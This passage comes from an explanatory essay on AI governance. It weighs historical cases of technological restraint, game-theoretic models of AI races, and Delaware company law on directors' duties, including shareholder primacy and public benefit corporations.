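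The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

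The convention had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, so countries that kept the agreement had no reliable way to tell whether their rivals did too. Korzekwa cites the Soviet programme as the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people condemn.

### The determinists' reply

The founders of Mechanize set nuclear power aside because other fuels could replace it. Human cloning does not trouble them much either, since they think it would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. In their view, the real test is a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. They give four examples:

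- Many countries built and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them.
- Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but failed to curb the growth of Protestantism.
- Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad.
- The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

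*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls for the ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, concedes that earlier cases of restraint often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits. AI, by contrast, is likely to be extremely useful to businesses and armies well before its development would have to stop.

Nuclear weapons, the determinists' best example, support only part of their argument. The United States built the bomb, and the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites historians who describe those years as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Yet most countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts between 31 and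 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and says they abandoned the majority. This history suggests that governments can limit how many countries have a powerful technology, but such limits would offer little protection if a single owner could cause a catastrophe.

The printing press, the machinery and the encryption software already existed when governments tried to control them. AI Impacts argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping others from copying one that already exists, because the copier knows that it works and what it is good for. Controls on encryption also worked for longer than the 1990s alone might suggest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that American export rules held back private development and use of encryption until 1996.

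These three examples therefore suggest that it would be hard to stop the spread of AI models that companies have already trained, since anyone who obtains the files can copy them. They are weaker evidence that nobody could prevent the training of a more capable model.

### Does the criterion work?

The determinists' criterion makes a prediction for each of the six cases, if we judge the technology by what people knew at the time.

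| Technology | Substitutes | Gain people expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Animal insulin, but nothing for most other uses | Large, within years | Seven-month pause, then growth under rules |
| Human cloning | Other fertility treatments | Small | No verified case in 30 years |
| Heritable gene editing | Embryo screening, for most couples | Moderate, larger over generations | One scientist known to have broken the norm |
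| US nuclear power | Coal and gas | Large | Very little new construction for decades |
| CFCs | Incomplete at first | Large, already earning profits | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, for a few powers | Uncertain | Open programmes ended, a secret one grew |

The criterion fits the six cases fairly well. None is a technology that people permanently gave up despite expecting a large, quick gain and having no substitute. Recombinant DNA came closest, but scientists suspended only part of the work, and only for a few months.

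But the criterion would have been hard to apply in advance. The officials who expected in 1973 that reactors would supply most American electricity already knew about coal. Regulation later made nuclear power expensive, which made coal and gas look like good substitutes. The prospect of a ban on CFCs led DuPont to look for replacements. In both cases the restraint changed the conditions that the criterion treats as fixed. This problem is more specific than Drago's complaint that the determinists' position can never be wrong.

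To forecast with the criterion, one would have to record, before the outcome is known, how good the nearest substitute is, how much adopters expect to gain and how soon. For AI able to do most human work, the nearest substitute would be poor and adopters would expect to gain an enormous amount within years or decades, so the criterion clearly predicts that attempts to prevent it will fail. AI Impacts replies that policymakers can't know whether the promised wealth will arrive, since the promises sound much like the hype about other technologies. That doubt will weaken as AI companies earn more money.

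A technology can be worth trillions of dollars to society but very little to any company that might build it. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases AI Impacts studied show strong resistance to temptation. He expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power. CFCs are the most relevant of the six cases to the claim about shareholders, because companies were already profiting from them. The companies gave them up when governments required it and they had something else to sell.

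### What systematic research has found

AI Impacts looks for what it calls "resisted technological temptations", cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere) and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa puts the potential benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.

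Korzekwa concludes that social norms can stop valuable technologies, especially when enforceable regulation supports them. An executive who built a reactor without permission would lose far more than the fine. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something useful. Scientists have the most influence early on, when a field is small. They can also end a restraint quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

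The estimates behind these conclusions are rough. Korzekwa says earlier challenge trials for covid vaccines might have saved "many thousands" of lives, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a range of 100,000 to a million.

Maas's survey is much wider. In an online discussion, he said it included about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis. His published examples include radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which never got past the design stage. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than we would expect from rational self-interest, and often better than people at the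 time expected.

Neither project can show how often restraint succeeds. Maas points out that abandoned technologies leave few records, and that historians may later assume they would never have worked, so his list probably misses many cases. But researchers looking for restraint will also find examples that only resemble it. For instance, Maas suggests that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time may be a better explanation. AI Impacts finds candidates for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, reading and asking other people, which produces useful examples but not a representative sample.

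Secret programmes distort the record in the other direction, by making restraint look more successful than it was. In 1985, a list of successful restraints would have included Soviet biological weapons, because the programme was still secret. Most of the successes are also recent. AI Impacts says most of its evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years, so it is some guide to a pause of a century but very little guide to one of a thousand years.

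### What made restraint hold, and what AI has

Restraint lasted longest where there were few producers, outsiders could see what they were doing, customers had cheap substitutes, people shared a fear of the technology, and governments could enforce the rules. Frontier AI has the first of these features, few producers. Peter Barnett of MIRI reports in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that only a handful of suppliers provide the specialised memory and machines required.

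Training a frontier model is also fairly visible for now, because it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. But Korzekwa warns that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Once a company has trained a model, it needs only a few chips to run it.

Training will also become easier to hide if algorithms keep improving. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years at the slowest rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest.

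AI has no cheap substitute that does everything its developers promise. Existing models could be a partial substitute, and the halt that Peter Barnett describes would let people keep using them. Continued access would reduce what customers lose from a halt, but it would not satisfy a government that expects a better model to give its rival a military advantage.

Fear of AI is widespread but not yet shared in the way fear of ozone loss was. One objection in the discussion of *Efficacy of AI Activism* is that policymakers won't treat AI like CFCs without a clear scientific consensus that it threatens human survival, and that earlier campaigns did not face companies prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Accidents might change opinion, as they did with nuclear power. But Korzekwa points out that the danger from reactors grows with their number, whereas a single AI system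 might threaten the whole world, so a level of restraint that worked for reactors might be inadequate for AI.

Enforceable law is the feature AI most clearly lacks. No international treaty limits how powerful a model anyone may train. Peter Barnett proposes banning training runs above a set amount of computing power and keeping chips in data centres that rival states can inspect. A state could secretly break such an agreement, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. Barnett also expects governments to be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

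## Does competition force companies to put speed before safety?

People who think shareholder incentives override ethical concerns expect AI companies to behave like the makers of CFCs and choose profit until a law stops them. The usual explanation is greed. Economists also have another explanation, that competition leads companies to the same result even if their leaders would prefer to be careful.

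### Survival of the profitable

In *market selection*, firms that give up profit lose capital and customers to firms that do not. The economist Armen Alchian described it in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon everyone still moving is on that road, though nobody chose it for the petrol. In the same way, an economist can predict which firms will survive without knowing what their managers want. If wages rise, firms that use fewer workers per machine will have lower costs and become more common, even if every manager denies having changed the workforce.

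Managers also imitate visibly successful firms when nobody knows what causes success, so a practice can spread before any firm has failed. If the leading AI company releases a new model every few months, its rivals may adopt the same schedule without knowing whether it helped the leader.

Alchian's theory leaves more room for ethics than the claim that shareholder incentives override ethical concerns. A firm needs some profit to survive, but not the largest profit possible, and its success depends on how it compares with its actual rivals. He pointed out that the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. If every AI company tested its models for an extra six months, none would lose customers to the others. Caution endangers a company when a rival skips the tests and attracts customers by releasing sooner.

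Andrei Shleifer, in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), explains how one firm's misconduct can change what its rivals do. In one of his examples, a shoe manufacturer dislikes employing children and will accept a lower income to avoid it. A rival hires children, who are cheaper than adults even after allowing for their lower output, and cuts its prices. The first manufacturer has to match those prices, so his income falls and he can afford less of everything he values, including good conduct. Eventually he either closes or hires children too, though he is no greedier than before.

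Shleifer doubts that customers will solve the problem. They may turn against child labour in the long run, but meanwhile they want cheap shoes, and a subcontractor who waits for opinion to change will go bankrupt. He is more hopeful about whole societies, because competition makes them richer, and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct, through both law enforcement and private choices. But that takes decades, so it offers little protection against an irreversible AI accident.

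Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reply that fiercer competition does not necessarily make companies less ethical. When customers can switch easily, a scrupulous company loses more sales. But competition also reduces the profit on each sale, so each lost sale costs the company less. They show that the two effects cancel out if prices can adjust freely, companies care about harm in proportion to how much they sell, and the cost of better conduct also rises in proportion to sales.

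The condition about costs fits AI poorly. A shoe manufacturer pays the higher adult wage on every pair, but an AI company pays for many of its safety tests once per model, however many people use it. A company that loses customers to new rivals must spread that cost over fewer sales. Dewatripont and Tirole also make an exception for unusually ethical suppliers. Intense competition can push these suppliers into losses, so they end up behaving like less ethical rivals unless someone shelters them. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) argues that competition tends to drive such suppliers out of the market.

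### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies are developing similar AI systems, and each can be careful or fast. The table shows what one of them earns, in made-up units. Its rival faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3 | 1 |
| **Fast** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival is careful, the company earns 4 by being fast and only 3 by being careful. If the rival is fast, the company earns 2 by being fast and only 1 by being careful. Being fast is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies choose it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

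Now suppose a company must pay a penalty *p* for being fast. A fast company then earns 4 − *p* against a careful rival and 2 − *p* against a fast one, while a careful company still earns 3 or 1. Being careful earns more in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a fast company earns 2.5 against a careful rival, where a careful company would earn 3, and 0.5 against a fast rival, where a careful company would earn 1. Both companies therefore choose to be careful, and each earns 3 without paying the penalty.

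The risk of a lawsuit can replace a fine, since a 10 per cent chance of losing a case that costs 15 also costs a company 1.5 on average. Customers could achieve the same result by paying careful companies a premium of more than 1.

A prisoner's dilemma may explain why executives call for a slowdown that they do not carry out alone. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies, including his own, should slow down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. However, executives who only wanted to look responsible would say the same thing.

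Real companies also compete repeatedly, so each can make its own restraint depend on its rival's, if it trusts what it sees of the rival's behavior. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a repeated race between two companies that lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development earns more in each round whatever the rival does, but every unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company will lose all its earnings at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a similar race responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that companies trying to catch up may be the most tempted to cut corners, although volunteers in an experiment may not behave like company directors.

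### A model of the race to build AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
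- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a much stronger one by skimping on safety.

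Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then chooses the same safety level and wins with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs it ε/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which gives

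*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if this number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Similar calculations cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
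| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real value of μ, so these percentages are not forecasts. If μ were close to zero, the teams would take no precautions. The comparisons between rows and columns are more useful. In this table, more teams, more hostility and more information each make a disaster more likely.

Information adds to the danger because teams can use it to judge when taking risks will help them. A team that knows it is weak will gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40 per cent.

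Adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5, and μ is 6 (which means skill matters much more than risk-taking). In that case, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

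All these results depend on the assumption that safety work slows a team down, since the model subtracts safety from each team's score. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states as fact that it is faster and easier to develop human-level AI without regard for safety, but its source is an unpublished paper from 2022. Even if safety work sped a company up a little, competition would create some pressure to spend less on it if the same money would speed the company up more elsewhere. Money probably would do more for speed elsewhere when the safety work is a test that delays a release. This is less plausible for research that makes a model follow instructions reliably, because customers want that too.

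The model also assumes a single finish line and a large prize for reaching it first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. It also points out that a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some studies find this often outweighs the benefit of being first. If the same is true of AI, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

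*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two later models, which change some of the earlier conclusions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, which agrees with most of the results in *Racing to the Precipice*. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Competing companies may therefore still be cautious without a regulator when a disaster would hurt them too.

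Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble keeping to a slow pace when they can hide their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy made the race safer, but the teams in their model make no agreements with each other. Firms trying to slow down together need to know whether their rivals are slowing down too, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

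The model in *Racing to the Precipice* does not include shareholders. A team could be a government laboratory whose members care only about preventing a hostile country from winning. The model therefore supports the view that rivalry can override caution, but it gives no reason to think that abolishing shareholders would end the race.

### When safety pays

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they do not generally compete by making their products less safe. Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, think the most likely reason is that an unsafe drug costs its manufacturer a great deal. Regulators can keep it off the market, injured patients can sue, and doctors can stop prescribing it. In the two-company game, this amounts to a penalty above 1.

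The same pressures could work on AI companies. Customers who can judge safety will pay less for a dangerous product, and a company with a bad reputation will lose later sales too. Insurance can also make a company pay for some of its risk before anything goes wrong, if the insurer charges more to cover risky practices.

Askell and colleagues analyse companies as if they cared only about profit, which they treat as a worst case. They recognise that employees and investors often care about what their company does to other people, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so.

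Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. An airline passenger cannot inspect the flight software, and someone who buys an AI model is in a similar position. Even the model's developers cannot fully explain why it produces a particular answer. Mills reports that the leading companies' models now show less of how they arrive at their answers, while those companies are promising outside checks. The evaluators' ties to the industry give customers another reason to doubt those checks.

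Customers who cannot tell companies apart may judge the industry as a whole. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, adapt Dewatripont and Tirole's model to this situation. In their version, each company pays the full cost of its own good conduct but gets only a share of the resulting improvement in the industry's reputation, which is one-fifth if there are five companies. If customers value good conduct, adding competitors therefore makes each company behave worse. The effect would disappear if customers could check each company separately, so trustworthy safety ratings for individual AI models could make caution more profitable.

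Even a heavily regulated industry can fail to put safety first. Homeland Security Newswire cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid because it was under pressure to catch up with its rival Airbus. People died as a result. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes, but the lost orders and large settlements came too late to change its decision. An incentive to be safe works only if managers expect that harm will occur and that the company will bear the consequences.

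Reporting from September 2026 suggests that investors in AI were rewarding speed. Homeland Security Newswire describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to dominate the market before their planned share listings, which could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. This reporting does not measure what investors would give up for safety. A more informative study would compare changes in a company's sales and valuation after a serious safety failure with changes at its rivals over the same period.

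The evidence about customers is ambiguous. Mills reports that some people see open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as safer than the leading companies' models. But a business may call a model safe because it can run the model on its own computers and keep its data private. A developer can satisfy that customer without doing anything to stop the model from harming other people.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

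In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars because of a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as the people inside the cars. Drivers will pay for brakes that protect them, but pedestrians have no part in the sale. Askell and colleagues use this example to explain an *external cost*, which is harm from a company's activity that falls on people outside the company and does not appear in its accounts.

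AI can produce many kinds of external costs. If a court buys software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer from its mistakes. An employer that buys an automated system saves money, but the workers the system replaces lose their wages. Future generations may suffer from decisions made now, but they cannot boycott or sue a company.

In the two-company game, suppose each fast company causes harm worth 8 to outsiders. If both are fast, the companies earn 4 between them and outsiders lose 16. This harm doesn't change the companies' own earnings, so fast is still the better choice for each. If courts make companies pay for a tenth of the harm they cause, the penalty is 0.8, which is too small to change that choice. Companies would have to pay for more than an eighth of the harm before caution became the better choice.

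Very large harms are especially hard to charge to the company responsible, because it can't pay more than it has. For example, if a company worth $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If it cares only about money, it will spend no more than $5 billion to remove a risk that society should pay up to $100 billion to remove. Insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay.

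Other harms are too spread out for a court to trace. If AI-generated text makes people trust online sources less, nobody can say how much of the damage one company did. Askell and colleagues therefore expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harms. They also think if AI advances in sudden leaps, rules that apply before a system's release may work better than lawsuits and lost sales afterwards.

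Companies sometimes ask to be regulated. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition, a technology it sold, and warned that others could use it to invade people's privacy or suppress political speech. A law requiring safeguards imposes their cost on every company, not just those that would have built them anyway. But regulators need to understand the technology well enough to write good rules, and AI companies can move to countries with weaker ones.

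### How much room the leading companies have

Competition puts much more pressure on a subcontractor with thin profit margins than on a rich company with few rivals. Shleifer writes that "the richer the competitor, the more it will pay for being ethical." His example is Nike, whose brand lets it earn more than an ordinary shoe manufacturer. Protesters can persuade Nike to stop using child labour because it can afford the extra cost.

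By this reasoning, the largest technology companies have considerable freedom to slow down. Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their advertising profits, and neither would go bankrupt because it released a model six months late. Their managers might still fear losing customers or researchers, but that is a weaker pressure than the threat of closure. Shleifer warns, however, that even the richest American universities compete so hard for staff and students that their large endowments at best delay their turn to commercial activities.

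Companies without a rich parent firm depend more on investors. According to Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), markets can eliminate a firm when it uses up its past profits or when it fails to raise new capital. A young AI company may have no past profits, so its survival depends on what investors expect. Investors can keep a careful company alive for years if they are patient, or a reckless one if they are too optimistic.

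Shleifer shows how competition for investors can damage standards. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, many young companies paid their running costs by selling shares. Their survival could depend on a high share price, and some manipulated their reported earnings to keep it high. An AI company that needs to raise billions of dollars may have a similar reason to exaggerate its progress or play down its risks.

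Market selection does not always favour the firm that pursues profit most aggressively. Blume and Easley report a result by the economists Dutta and Radner about firms with unpredictable profits. A firm that maximises expected payments to its owners keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that pays its owners less and keeps more cash can have a better chance of surviving. This caution protects the company, but it protects outsiders only when the same accident would ruin both.

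Askell and colleagues cite research on perpetual races which finds that the further ahead the leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. A rich company with a long lead can therefore wait, while a company that is a few months behind and running out of money may have to choose between neglecting safety and closing. If the rich company skips its safety tests anyway, competition is a poor explanation, and we have to look at what its directors and shareholders want.

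## Does the law require directors to put shareholders first?

Hinton believes the law requires big companies to try to maximise profits. If he is right, even a rich company far ahead of its rivals must release a profitable model. His claim rests on *shareholder primacy*, the doctrine that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. American judges often endorse this doctrine, but they seldom enforce it against directors who have made an honest business decision.

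Company law in the United States is mostly state law. Start-ups usually incorporate in Delaware, so decisions by Delaware judges matter most to AI companies.

### Ford, craigslist and Hobby Lobby

The Ford Motor Company made a profit of about $60 million in the year to July 1916 and had more than $50 million in cash. Henry Ford, who owned 58 per cent of the shares, decided to stop paying special dividends. He also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could sell every car it made at the old price. He said he wanted "to employ still more men" and help them build up their homes. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company, sued for a larger dividend.

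In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", the statement people quote most often in support of Hinton's claim. The court made the company pay a dividend, but it let Ford build his new factories and left his prices alone, explaining that "the judges are not business experts" and that companies must often plan far ahead.

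Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence a gratuitous remark. The judges could have relied on an older rule, which they also cited, that directors must not arbitrarily hold back profits the company doesn't need. Courts in other states don't have to follow the decision, though ProMarket notes that it has influenced American law for a century.

The leading case in the Delaware courts is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The auction company eBay owned 28.4 per cent of craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster owned the rest. When eBay started a competing service, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "poison pill", a plan that dilutes the holding of anyone who acquires too many shares. They told the court they wanted to protect the site's public-service culture from whoever might buy it after their deaths.

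The judge cancelled the plan. He admired the two men's wish to serve communities but held that directors of a for-profit company could not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejected maximising shareholders' wealth. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He also found that the two men had really adopted the plan to punish eBay.

This ruling is narrower than it sounds. Judges examine poison pills more strictly than ordinary business decisions because directors can use them to keep their jobs. The judge did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements. He also upheld a change to the board's election rules that stopped eBay from choosing a director on its own, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

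People who reject Hinton's claim usually cite *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) considered whether a religious freedom law protects companies with religious owners. The majority wrote that corporate law today does not require companies to seek profit "at the expense of everything else". A company may, for example, spend more on pollution control than the law requires.

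But the majority added the condition "so long as its owners agree". The families who owned the companies in that case did agree, whereas eBay had objected to craigslist's conduct. The remark is also weak authority for AI companies in Delaware, because the case concerned religious freedom and the companies came from Pennsylvania and Oklahoma.

### Why a cautious board would usually win

Suppose the board of an ordinary Delaware company delays the release of a new model for six months because tests suggest it would help criminals break into hospital computers. The company loses $2 billion in sales, and a shareholder sues the directors.

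Under the *business judgment rule*, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make in good faith, on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest. The shareholder would therefore have to show that the directors meant to harm the company or deliberately neglected their duties, or that the delay was so irrational that it wasted the company's money. If the directors had studied the tests and discussed the lawsuits that an attack might bring, she would almost certainly lose, and she would probably lose even if the model later proved harmless.

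Weiss (2026) argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that AI companies have largely overstated the danger of shareholder lawsuits. Even under shareholder primacy, directors may protect outsiders if they believe it will benefit shareholders in the long run. That argument is easy to make for AI safety, since a dangerous product can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Some scholars Weiss cites think the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth is practically unenforceable unless directors admit to ignoring it.

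Start-up directors have further protection from lawsuits. They can ask investors to promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions, and Delaware courts will enforce such a promise if it is narrow and reasonable. Venture capitalists also avoid suing founders, because other founders might then refuse their money. This reluctance to sue will weaken if AI companies go public, since someone who buys a few shares on the stock market has no reputation among founders to protect. The business judgment rule will still apply to the directors' decisions.

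However, the rule also protects directors who act hastily, so the law allows caution without requiring it. If the board had studied the same tests and released the model immediately, a shareholder who sued after an accident would face the same obstacles, provided the release was legal.

### Where the duty has force

Ford and the owners of craigslist got into trouble partly because of what they said. Ford's testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought his company had made too much money, and the craigslist directors did not seriously try to show that their culture increased profits. An AI company's directors would take a similar risk if they announced that they would permanently sacrifice shareholders' money for the good of humanity, and would be much safer saying that dangerous products ruin companies.

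This encourages directors to describe ethical decisions as commercial ones, but they can't invent a commercial reason. Weiss warns that misleading investors about how a company weighs safety against profit could be securities fraud.

The duty to shareholders is strongest when a board sells the company for cash. Directors can no longer argue that protecting outsiders will help shareholders in the long run, because the shareholders are being bought out. Under the 1986 Delaware case *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes*, the directors must try to get the best price reasonably available. If a reckless buyer offered $100 billion for an AI company and a careful one offered $90 billion, the directors of an ordinary corporation would generally have to prefer the reckless buyer, assuming both deals were equally likely to close.

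### Public benefit corporations

Since 2013 Delaware has let companies choose a different duty. A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things:

- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- one or more public benefits that the company names in its founding certificate.

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of these companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. It doesn't rank the three interests or specify how much weight each should get. Directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one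 that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test close to the business judgment rule.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $500 billion, a listing would therefore cut the holding needed from $10 billion to $2 million. Many more investors could then sue, but they might want higher profits rather than more safety.

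Members of the public who are harmed can't enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests. Under the law, neither the public benefit nor their own interest in the company's conduct creates a duty to them, and they don't own the shares needed to sue. They can still bring an ordinary injury claim if they have one, but they can't ask a judge to stop a release on the grounds that the directors gave their safety too little weight.

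In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) suggests that Delaware's attorney general could step in on the public's behalf. However, the ownership requirement covers "any action" to enforce the balance, so the attorney general would probably need another legal basis, such as the law governing charities. Latsonas also quotes Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company that is a public benefit corporation. Curtis worries that the form lets companies appear to do good while carrying on as usual. The law requires public benefit corporations to report on their public benefit only every two years and only to shareholders, though they can choose to do more.

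The public benefit form does make a difference when someone buys the company. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025, and two of its largest lenders took control through a financing deal. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that the independent committee formed to evaluate the deal had breached its duties. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in July 2026. According to Reed Smith, the court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get the highest price when control of the company changes. The directors in the earlier example could therefore accept the careful buyer's $90 billion.

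Weiss, writing before that decision, thought the form added little to the freedom that directors of an ordinary corporation already have. He is probably still right about everyday choices, such as when to release a model. The decision gives directors more freedom when the company is being sold, but it doesn't show that anyone could force them to put the public first.

### Investors who own many companies

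A pension fund that owns shares in most large companies bears some of the harm that any one of them causes. Suppose it owns 1 per cent of every listed company. An AI company earns an extra $10 billion by releasing a model early, and criminals use the model to cause $15 billion of damage to other listed companies. The fund gains $100 million on its AI shares and loses $150 million on the rest. But a founder who owns 10 per cent of the AI company and nothing else gains $1 billion.

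A shareholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook, sued its directors, arguing that they should do what is best for the whole economy because sensible investors spread their money across many companies (Morris James, 2024). According to Midpage's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, he complained that Meta had pursued profit despite harms such as damage to young people's mental health. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders had different interests from diversified shareholders because much of their wealth was in Meta.

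In 2024, the Delaware courts rejected the argument that a company's directors must also protect its shareholders' other investments. Directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, and the judge thought the point so basic that earlier courts had felt no need to state it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees that boards have no duty to reduce harm to the rest of a shareholder's portfolio, but argues that they may still have discretion to do so.

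Diversified investors could press for caution, since they gain little when one company they own takes customers from another. But they have a financial reason to prevent only some of the harm, because an accident that injures people without reducing the value of any listed company costs them nothing.

### Profit or shareholders' welfare?

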